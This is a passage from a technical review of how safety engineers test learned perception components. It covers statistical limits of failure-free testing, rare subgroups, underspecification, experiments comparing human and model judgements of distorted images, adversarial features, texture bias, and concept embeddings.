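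Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should therefore give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 without one. To give even odds on a billion hours, the assessor would need to observe a billion hours without a failure. An assessor who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe that claim before testing starts.

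Evidence about learned categories could inform this prior belief. An assessor with good evidence that a detector responds to body shape rather than bags has reason to start with more confidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with evidence from design and verification. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the system meets a target, and then calculates the lowest final confidence compatible with them. The paper applies this method to automated vehicles, but assessors could in principle use evidence about features in the same way if it were good enough to quantify.

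Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They rejected a common reading of the 1993 paper, which took it to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They added that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but had also shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the rule that decides whether an output is correct. For a pedestrian detector, the doubt is whether simulated pictures affect the network as real ones would.

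### Rare groups disappear in the average

The bound applies to the average over all inputs. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of inputs and the model fails on half of them. The group then contributes 0.05 percentage points to the error rate (0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005). If the model is wrong on 2% of everything else, the group raises the overall error rate from 2% to about 2.05%. A test on 10,000 images would include about ten members of the group. Chance alone typically shifts the measured error rate in a test of that size by 0.14 points, nearly three times the group's effect.

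A strict bound on the overall failure rate also protects small groups. If the model fails on at most a share p of all inputs, it fails on at most p/g of a group that forms a share g of them. For a group that makes up 0.1% of inputs, an overall rate of one in a million means the group's failure rate can't exceed one in 1,000. But 10,000 trials without a failure only support an overall bound of 0.03%, which is compatible with a failure rate of 30% in the group.

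Engineers can test a group directly once they can describe it. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 1% of the group, they need to test 299 members without a failure. If the group makes up one in 1,000 inputs, a random sample would need about 300,000 inputs to contain that many, so engineers would normally seek the members out. They can easily do this for wheelchair users, but not for a group that exists only as a learned category, such as people whose coats have a texture the network treats as foliage, until somebody discovers the group.

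Rare groups also limit the benefit of adding a second detector. Suppose two detectors each fail on half of this group and nowhere else, so each has a failure rate of 0.05%. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in four million. But because their failures all fall within this group, both fail on 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 of all inputs, or one in 4,000, even if their failures are independent within the group. This is a thousand times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in conventional software. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so a separately written version is more likely to fail on it too.

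Averages can also hide different kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad examine a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. They compare analyses that distinguish these failures with analyses that only count them. The results agree when there are no failures. But after roughly 9 × 10¹¹ successes followed by one failure, one of the detailed analyses requires about 10¹³ further successes to restore 95% confidence, a thousand times as many as the analyses that only count failures. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further successes restores it. A log that records only "correct" and "wrong" can therefore lead to overconfidence even when the assessor is trying to be cautious.

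### Coverage is counted in human attributes

Engineers who cannot rely on a random sample to contain enough rare cases usually plan their data by attributes. Six attributes with four values each, such as four levels of rain and four kinds of road, make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, or cells. Filling every cell with ten images takes 40,960 images, which is a manageable dataset.

But ten successes in a cell are weak evidence. The exact zero-failure bound supports only a failure rate of at most 26% in that cell, and it assumes that the ten images are a random sample of what the cell contains in use. If the images came from staged scenes in which every actor wore a backpack, all 4,096 cells are full and none contains a person without one. Adding "carries something" as a seventh attribute with two values would double the number of cells to 8,192 and reveal 4,096 empty ones, but the engineers would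 have to think of adding it.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain what such a table lacks. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for a probability distribution over the inputs that a program will receive. An ODD says which conditions can occur, but not how often, so Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile without the distribution. They define the risk of an automated vehicle as the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from that distribution. Divided into cells, this is

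p = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ

where wᵢ is how often cell i occurs in use and θᵢ is the failure rate within it. A coverage count shows only that someone has tested each cell. It leaves the w's unknown and says little about the θ's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100% coverage. They also point out that dividing continuous quantities such as speed or rain into levels is arbitrary, which limits the credibility of a coverage count.

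A random sample catches weaknesses on any common kind of input, including kinds that no one has named, while coverage planning catches weaknesses on rare inputs that the planners have listed. Neither is likely to catch a weakness on rare, unlisted inputs, so a category mismatch can remain hidden there even in an otherwise excellent test programme.

Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, favours collecting data that covers all cases well, especially hazardous ones, because the guarantees of learning theory hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Errors can be arbitrarily large if use concentrates on a region that the data covers badly. He would estimate the risk separately, using a simulator that makes dangerous situations much more frequent than they really are. Engineers correct for this by multiplying each result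 by P(s)/Q(s), the real probability of situation s divided by its probability in the simulation.

Dietterich gives an example from Moss and others, who used this kind of search to find failures of a runway detector. Of the situations the search tried, 57.2% were failures, compared with 0.6% under ordinary random sampling. The corrected estimate of the failure probability was 0.58%, so the search found failures far more efficiently without exaggerating the risk. But the P in the correction is still someone's model of normal operation. If tyre marks on the runway confuse the detector and the simulator does not draw them, the estimate leaves out those failures.

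Dietterich also proposes checking what the network does between training examples by measuring how far its output departs from a straight line between its outputs for two neighbouring examples. A large departure shows where to collect another example. He adds that this works only in a "semantic space", whose coordinates are things like vehicle positions rather than pixel values, and that the methods for calculating the largest departure may not scale. Because people choose the coordinates, the check can find odd behaviour between two positions of a cyclist but will miss a dependence on something the coordinates omit.

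### When conditions change

The formula for p also shows how the error rate can change when a system moves to a new environment. Suppose the group that made up 0.1% of inputs makes up 5% in a new district. The model still fails on half of the group, but the group's contribution to the error rate rises from 0.05 to 2.5 percentage points. The model and its failure rate on every group are unchanged, so the rise comes entirely from the group's frequency, which the test never measured.

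Littlewood and Strigini emphasise that a product's reliability depends on its environment. When they wrote, engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to characterise the stress that an environment places on software. Engineers can over-design a mechanical part for a known stress, such as heat, and then trust it under milder conditions. Software, in their account, fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than on too much of one quantity. Learned components generally have the same problem. If wet asphalt confuses a detector even when no rain is falling, an engineer who has tested it in heavy rain can't assume that light rain will be easier for it.

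People are likely to notice a change they have a word for, such as the arrival of electric scooters, but they may miss one that affects only the model. Suppose a city replaces its street lamps with a type that flickers faster than the eye can see, and the flicker puts faint bands across the camera image. The description of the operating domain, "lit urban road at night", is still accurate. Statistical guarantees for individual outputs, such as those of conformal prediction, don't solve this problem by themselves, because in their basic form they too depend on inputs in service resembling the earlier data.

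A long clean record can mislead when conditions persist. Salako and Muhammad calculate that if an assessor has some doubt that trials are independent, confidence that the failure rate is below 1% first rises with the number of failure-free trials, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. This happens because the system may be reliable, or it may have met a long benign stretch in which even an unreliable system would succeed. The calculation takes the worst case that the assessor has not ruled out, so it gives a limit on what the record can prove, not an estimate of what is probably true. They add that their results apply only between significant changes to the software or its surroundings. A team that retrains its detector every month would have to start a new count each time, or justify carrying over some of the earlier evidence.

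### Equal scores, different models

Models trained on the same data can learn different categories. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a misleading dataset, such as one in which doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous. A misleading dataset should push every model towards the same fault, whereas under underspecification a model's fault depends on chance.

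One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from early data. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, but also if β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not help to choose between them.

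D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks by training groups of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used. They confirmed that the models scored almost equally on an ordinary test, then gave them stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

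| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong change of brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviations are the evidence for underspecification, since the fall in accuracy shows only that the stress tests are hard. Copies of ResNet-50 that were practically indistinguishable on the ordinary test differed about 20 times as much on pixelated images, and a copy's ordinary score poorly predicted its score on distorted images. The copies differed much less on images with altered brightness, so the ordinary data evidently constrained some aspects of behaviour better than others.

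The medical experiments are closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and sampling error would not readily explain the difference. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on all four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one. A hospital choosing between them by ordinary test score could not have known which would suit its camera.

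A second experiment, with ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, gave weaker evidence. For one of the darker skin types, accuracy varied between versions by more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03), but the variation for a lighter type was consistent with chance, and the analysis was exploratory. Unlike a new camera, skin type varies within the ordinary test data, so an average over all patients can hide differences between models even when the conditions of use match the test.

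These results are consistent with the zero-failure bound, which holds for each model separately on inputs like those in its test. But underspecification makes it harder to extend a good result to a new environment, a small group or the next model from the same training procedure. The experiments are limited as evidence about safety because they used networks from 2020 and earlier, and some of the distortions were harsher than most cameras would encounter. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test but still showed the effect, so larger models and more data had not removed it at that time.

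Later tests of driving systems use a search for bad behaviour instead of a fixed list of stress tests. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method by Wang and others that takes recorded traffic, alters the paths of other vehicles to make a driving system fail, and simulates what its laser sensor would then have measured. Collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the altered cases brought the collision rate down to 17.7%, still far from safe under this kind of attack, and Dietterich leaves open how much additional rounds would help. Searching over vehicle paths is a much smaller task than searching over all possible sensor readings, but it also makes a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre easier to find than a dangerous texture.

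### Should engineers look for the model's own operating domain?

Ryan and McDermid (2024), both at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, draw a more radical conclusion. In their short position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, they argue that relying too much on a human-centred description of the operating domain leads to "false confidence" and missed safety problems.

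Ryan and McDermid accept that written descriptions of a system's operating domain work well for conventional systems, where simple sensors can check the limits. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers did, and can act when something falls outside the plan. A learned component offers neither advantage, because its operating domain consists of patterns in arrays of numbers. In one of their examples, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Tightening the written description, testing more unusual cases and adding training data will "plug a few more holes", but they don't think this addresses the underlying misalignment.

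They propose to keep the human description for designing the component, then examine the finished model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would compare this actual operating domain with the intended one and analyse the gaps for hazards. If another part of the system could compensate for a gap, they would use that. They would retrain only if the gap posed a severe risk that they could not reduce more effectively in another way. The results would also help them build better monitors, since conditions that are difficult for people, such as fog, may not be difficult for the model.

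An obvious objection is that a component is safe if it behaves acceptably, whether or not it uses the same categories as its designers. Police forces rely on dogs to find explosives and judge them by trials with hidden samples, although no handler can describe the categories into which a dog sorts smells. On this view, a category mismatch can do harm only if it affects outputs, and a sufficiently large and representative test will reveal any mismatch that does. Effort spent on studying a model's categories would therefore be better spent on more and better tests.

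Engineers can ignore the model's categories when they can test its behaviour enough to show that it meets the required failure rate. If a failure rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable, perhaps because a person checks every output, then 3,000 independent trials from a stable environment are enough. But if a function must not fail more than once in a hundred million uses, no one will run the 300 million independent trials needed before release. Engineers instead extrapolate from the inputs they have tested to others they consider similar. This is only sound if the model also treats those inputs as similar, so the safety argument depends on the model's categories even though it was meant to rest on behaviour alone.

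Ryan and McDermid's position has its own difficulties. A model returns an output for every input, so its internal workings do not define where it "works". The actual operating domain can only mean the set of inputs for which people judge the model's outputs acceptable. On this definition, both sides agree that safety depends on behaviour and disagree about how to find the boundary. The proposal also requires engineers to translate what they find inside the model into terms they can use in a hazard analysis. Ryan and McDermid call this a substantial challenge, and a poor translation could bring back the false confidence they want to avoid. Engineers might also have to repeat the work after each retraining.

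Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is, and they report no experiment. The arithmetic of rare groups and coverage supports their warning about human-centred descriptions, but it doesn't show that interrogating the model would work better. A fair comparison would give two teams the same model and budget. One team would test the model against the written operating domain, while the other would search for the model's actual operating domain. Researchers would then use a large set of fresh inputs from real use to see which team had predicted more of the failures. The result probably depends on how often people and models disagree about ordinary inputs, which researchers can measure directly.

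## Experiments comparing model and human judgement on the same inputs

Researchers measure how often people and models disagree by asking both the same question about the same pictures. Clear photographs reveal few differences, because people and models both answer correctly nearly every time. Most experimenters therefore alter the pictures, for example by blurring them or giving one object the surface of another, and see whose answers change. Because they compare only the answers, they can detect a category mismatch only once it affects the model's answers.

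### When a person can still see the car

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the comparison between human and model judgement into a testable requirement. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it must not affect the model's either. This is a partial specification of the kind that Salay and Czarnecki, who both worked on the paper, had earlier recommended for learned components. Engineers can check it without defining "car" or looking inside the model.

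The requirement needs a scale for how much an image has changed for a human viewer. Software settings do not provide one, since the same brightening makes a dark picture easier to read and a bright one harder. Hu and colleagues therefore start from visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visible information in an original picture x survives in the altered picture x′. Their measure of visual change is

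Δᵥ = 1 − VIF(x, x′)

The score is zero if the change improves the picture or is invisible according to a second formula. A value near 1 means that almost all the visible information has gone. The researchers chose eight realistic changes using CV-HAZOP, the hazard catalogue that Kuwajima and colleagues also recommend.

About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose "car" or "not car". For every type of change there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 judgements. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The team then sorted the pairs by how much they had visibly changed and used a statistical test to find two limits, the amount of change at which people become less accurate and the amount at which they stop giving the same answer as for the original.

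| Change to the picture | People stay as accurate up to Δᵥ = | People keep their answers up to Δᵥ = |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The paper gives two different pairs of limits for brightness, the eighth change, all between 0.80 and 0.87. Under the frost limits, a model must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. Its answers must also be as stable on frosted pictures with a visual change of up to 0.91 as they are on barely altered pictures. The second requirement needs no correct labels, so engineers could check it on unlabelled pictures from the road.

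None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements at 95% confidence, but the test is strict. A model passes only if its estimated drop in performance plus 1.645 standard errors is zero or less, so a model with no real drop would pass only about one time in 20. ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61, which is compatible with no loss. The models for ordinary photographs generally lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The models for small, low-resolution pictures did worse, and one lost 8 points under changes of contrast.

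Frost reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only from 99.57% to 99.07%, but this more than doubled its errors. Testing the stability requirement also revealed problems that accuracy scores didn't show. For example, one network ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed pictures but last for giving the same answer before and after compression.

A supplier could put such a requirement in a contract, and an assessor could check it. But it covers only the effect of changing a picture. A detector that misses a wheelchair user both in clear weather and through frost satisfies the stability requirement because its answer hasn't changed. The limits are also specific to one collection of images. On the low-resolution pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. Hu and colleagues treated every setting of each change as equally likely, which isn't true of any real climate, and a fifth of a second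 is less time than a driver usually has.

In a larger follow-up, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, covered the whole range from an intact picture to one with no visible information left. They tested 14 kinds of change on 7,718 people, who now had to choose among 16 categories. For each kind they plotted accuracy against visual change, and scored a model by

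H = 1 − L/A

where A is the area under the people's curve and L is the part of it by which people lead the model. A score of 1 means that the model does at least as well as people at every level. No model matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and stability, and the few that beat them did so by a small margin at particular levels.

Shen and colleagues also found that different types of noise affected people similarly but affected networks differently. A test plan written by a person may therefore group together types of noise that the model responds to differently. Testing with one type can replace testing with the others only if they also affect the model similarly.

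### A person in light haze

A car needs to locate people as well as identify what is in an image. *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on blurred and hazy images, using depth information from stereo cameras to make the simulated haze and blur more realistic than a uniform filter would. In some cases, performance dropped catastrophically after changes that a viewer could barely see.

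Such a detector attaches a strength between 0 and 1 to each detection, and engineers set a threshold below which the vehicle ignores it. A lower threshold finds more people but also produces more false detections. Koopman (2018), who worked on the study, shows the worst examples for one detector in a blog post of the same title. For the detector to keep finding the person after moderate blur or haze, engineers would have had to accept between 1,000 and 100,000 times as many false detections per image, too many for any usable vehicle to brake for.

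The detectors are old, and these were the images with the largest changes, so the results do not give a typical failure rate. The study also had no panel of human viewers comparable to Hu's. Still, it shows why a visibility limit in metres may be a poor safety margin for a detector, since haze that hardly bothers a driver can make the detector miss a person.

Haze occurs on roads, unlike some of the alterations in other experiments. But a test on single images leaves out the rest of the vehicle, which may correct a perception error or make it worse. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, a 2025 comparison of such tests, cites several studies in which testing perception alone on stored data was not enough to reveal failures of the whole system.

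### Useful patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to what they call non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the correct label well, but people cannot make sense of them and a tiny change can disrupt them.

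The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately mislabelled pictures. The researchers altered photographs imperceptibly until a trained network misclassified them, then labelled each one with the network's answer. A photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". They built a whole training set this way and trained a new network on nothing else. To a person, the labels would look wrong, yet the new network classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well.

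*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this dataset. In the first, the new labels are random, so a picture's visible content gives no clue to its label. In the second, the visible content does predict the label, but a network that learned from it would misclassify real images. For example, if every dog is labelled "cat", the network would call real dogs cats. Networks trained on this second version still learned the invisible patterns.

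Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, removing the non-robust features from a training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that networks trained on the modified set were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. Some of the accuracy that engineers measure in an ordinary test therefore comes from patterns nobody could have listed in a requirement.

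This is a serious problem for any argument that human inspection shows a dataset is adequate. Inspectors would have rejected a dataset that taught a network to classify real photographs, and they might approve one whose useful patterns will be missing when the system is in use. The experiment also suggests another way redundant recognisers could fail together. Both can depend on the same patterns, invisible to people, which would explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another.

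It is less certain how alien these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would assign to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that some non-robust features respond to small details linked to visible ones, and others to accidental regularities in the dataset. If so, people may be able to interpret more of these features than the altered images suggest.

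An adversarial example doesn't have to involve a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that only exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. Retraining could remove that blind spot or create another, and a second network might not share it.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn from patterns people do not see. But they altered pictures more precisely than anyone would outside a deliberate attack, so their results do not show how often rain, dirt or a new camera will disrupt those patterns.

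### Texture, shape and shortcuts

Networks use some features that people can see but would give less weight. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface pattern of a clock. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while convolutional networks, which build up their response from small neighbourhoods of pixels, mostly used texture.

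The result became a standard example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the training data and the ordinary test but fails where its designers wanted it to work. Fur is good evidence for a cat in most photographs, and training does not penalise a network for relying on it. If a person detector relies on a similar shortcut, engineers who assume that it recognises people by outline would worry about the wrong conditions.

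Experimenters summarise such tests with a ratio, which *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) sets out as

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) is the number of pictures for which the model names the object that supplied the shape, and N(texture) the number for which it names the one that supplied the texture. Pictures for which it names neither drop out. A model that gives 60 shape answers and 40 texture answers to 100 pictures scores 60%, but so does one that gives 6 and 4 and is wrong about the other 90. The same paper shows examples in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from.

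Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks that do better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generally rely less on texture. This suggested that texture bias was not a fixed property of such networks.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in the mixed pictures filled the background as well as the object, which favoured texture in networks that add up local evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

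Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two kinds against each other. They cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy its overall shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also destroyed the shapes of its parts. They removed texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people and a range of models classified pictures of everyday objects. The table shows what share of their original accuracy the people and the models retained.

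| | Overall shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The older style of network depended most on local shape. Better training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained without local shape. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, came close to people in every column. The gap between models and people has therefore narrowed on this measure, although not for every design.

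The test has weaknesses too. Burgert and colleagues selected most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 was very confident about them, so difficult cases are scarce. Shuffling pieces of a picture also resembles some distortions already used in modern training, and real streets do not look like shuffled pictures. A safety engineer can use the results to decide which disturbances to test, but matching columns do not prove that CLIP and people use the same categories.

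#### Medical images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the experiment, without human participants, on five sets of medical images. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of them, but not on the chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, and only a little on images of the retina and skin.

Doctors also use colour, so relying on it is not necessarily a mistake. But the colour of a tissue image also depends on the dye and the scanner. If a hospital changes either, the pathologist may read the slides as before while the model's answers shift. The experiment shows which changes deserve attention, but engineers would need images from the actual equipment to tell whether those changes cause errors.

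The same design could expose the shortcut in Adelard's example, where a model recognises the name of the hospital on an X-ray. Covering the name should not affect a radiologist's reading, so a change in the model's output would show that it relies on the name, but experimenters would have to suspect this already to test for it.

A shortcut may also affect a subgroup that nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset labels X-rays only as "collapsed lung" or "normal", and most patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest tube. A model could score well by detecting tubes but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Comparing its overall accuracy with doctors' would not reveal this. Researchers would have to separate patients with tubes from those without, or examine the cases where doctors and the model disagree.

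### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Error consistency is a measure of whether two observers fail on the same pictures. It compares c(obs), the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, with c(exp), the share that chance alone would produce given how accurate each of them is:

κ = (c(obs) − c(exp)) / (1 − c(exp))

Suppose a person and a model each classify 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91% instead, κ is 0.5 and both are wrong on 55 pictures, compared with 10 when κ is 0.

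A low κ can therefore be an advantage. If the person independently checks every output of the model, they will miss 55 of its 100 errors in the first case and 10 in the second. But a κ near 0 is a disadvantage earlier, when engineers decide what to test, because their experience of what people find difficult hardly helps them predict where the model will fail.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared how well 58 models and 19 people in a laboratory recognised objects in distorted pictures. Pictures from the web, on which models are trained, already include blur and compression, so the team invented six artificial distortions that such pictures are unlikely to contain, including mosaics of other images and scattered stickers. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at recognising distorted objects. In this study, the best models matched or beat the best person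 on most of the distortions, though people still beat every model on the pictures most severely broken up into vertical lines.

The newer models' mistakes were no more like people's than those of older models, with error consistency between people and models still ranging from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by methods people do not use, probably including the use of clues in the background. They find this reassuring because a model that uses several clues may still work when one is distorted.

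That is a strong argument against treating every departure from human categories as a defect. It is weaker support for a safety case that has to specify where the model stops working, because background cues can change without anyone recording it. These distortions also won't occur on a road. They stand in for unexpected conditions in general, so an engineer has to argue separately that success on the distortions carries over to those conditions.

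Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, studied how agreement between people and models changes as pictures get harder. They reanalysed an existing collection of human and model answers and graded each distortion by how far it reduced people's accuracy, which let them compare, for instance, blur and loss of contrast at the same difficulty. They excluded distortions so severe that people were only guessing, because agreement with guesses is meaningless.

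Convolutional networks made fairly human-like mistakes under mild distortion, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. CLIP and BLIP, which were trained on pictures with text, remained closest to people overall. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. An engineer setting a safety margin cannot assume that a model that fails like a person in light blur will still do so in heavy blur.

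The models in that study are several years old. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks with published human answers. In one task, ten people and all the models identified objects from 80 filled silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those also matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The median error agreement with people for the other 30 was 78% of the level between people.

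Some current models make human-like mistakes on silhouettes, whereas Xu and colleagues did not find such mistakes in older models tested on distorted photographs. But this similarity does not extend reliably to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi ranked the models on each of four tasks, including picking the odd one out among colours and among objects, and the rankings agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. A manufacturer could not use a good result on silhouettes to argue that a model groups road users as people do. Eighty pictures is also a small sample, and even the leading model's true score could be below the human level.

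### Current models on harder visual tasks

Models that describe pictures have improved in ways that matter for supervision. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that older systems often recognised something relevant but failed to mention it, while newer ones rarely did this. Misidentifications also became less frequent but still occur. One Gemini model, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun. The study sorts errors by type, so it provides little evidence of how often such mistakes would lead to harm.

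People do much better than models on some spatial tasks. In *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026), people were right about 79% to 87% of the time, depending on how many labels the picture contained. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 31% to 38% in its best setting for each group of pictures. Newer models have since been released, and the best of them may score differently. Still, the results show that a model can rival people at naming objects and do badly at judging whether a scene makes physical sense.

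The difference in accuracy between people and the best model is small and uncertain for lower-level properties of an image. *DistortBench* (2026) asked people and 18 models to identify the distortion in a picture. A majority vote of the human participants was right 65.7% of the time, and the best model was right 61.9% of the time, which is within the human figure's uncertainty range of 59.4% to 71.5%. People often find it hard to name what is wrong with an image, which is a reason for caution about monitors and test plans that rely on those names.

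Ordinary image processing can still reduce a recent model's accuracy. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribe 170 diagrams. The model transcribed 167 exactly from clean images, 153 after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 30, and 160 at setting 10, which compresses the image much more. Two levels of blur made almost no difference. The drop at setting 30 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drop at setting 10 could be, and so could the difference between the two settings.

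This comparison had no human participants and used diagrams rather than street scenes. But cameras and networks routinely compress images, so this alteration certainly occurs in use. If a model can perform better under stronger compression than under weaker compression, a test at the strongest permitted level does not cover the levels below it. Engineers would have to sample the whole range, as Shen and colleagues did for their 14 kinds of change.

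## Studies that look for human concepts inside a model

Several research groups have tried to translate a model's learned categories into human terms, because comparing answers does not show how the model reached them. With such a translation, an engineer could identify some of what the model responds to and cite it in a safety case. Ryan and McDermid's proposal to find a model's actual operating domain depends on this kind of translation.

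The idea predates today's deep networks. In the early 2000s, Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly at the University of York worked on safety-related neural networks whose behaviour people could read as rules. An engineer can check rules one at a time, which is practical when the inputs are a few named quantities such as temperature and pressure. A rule about a million pixel values would be unreadable, so researchers who study networks that process camera images look inside the network for something they can name.

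### Finding a direction for a concept

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty methods that link a human concept, such as "eye", to these numbers. Most of them look for a direction, called a concept embedding, in which the activations change when the concept appears.

Suppose engineers want to know whether a pedestrian detector responds to heads. They collect images that show heads and images that don't, run them all through the detector, and record the activations x at one layer. Then they fit a linear classifier, which means finding weights w and a constant b such that

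w · x + b

is positive for images with heads and negative for the others. The weights w form the concept vector, which points in the "head" direction. The engineers check it on images that they kept out of the fitting.

If the classifier works, the layer contains information about heads, but the detector may not use it. To test this, the engineers calculate how the detector's output f changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of w:

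S = w · ∇f(x)

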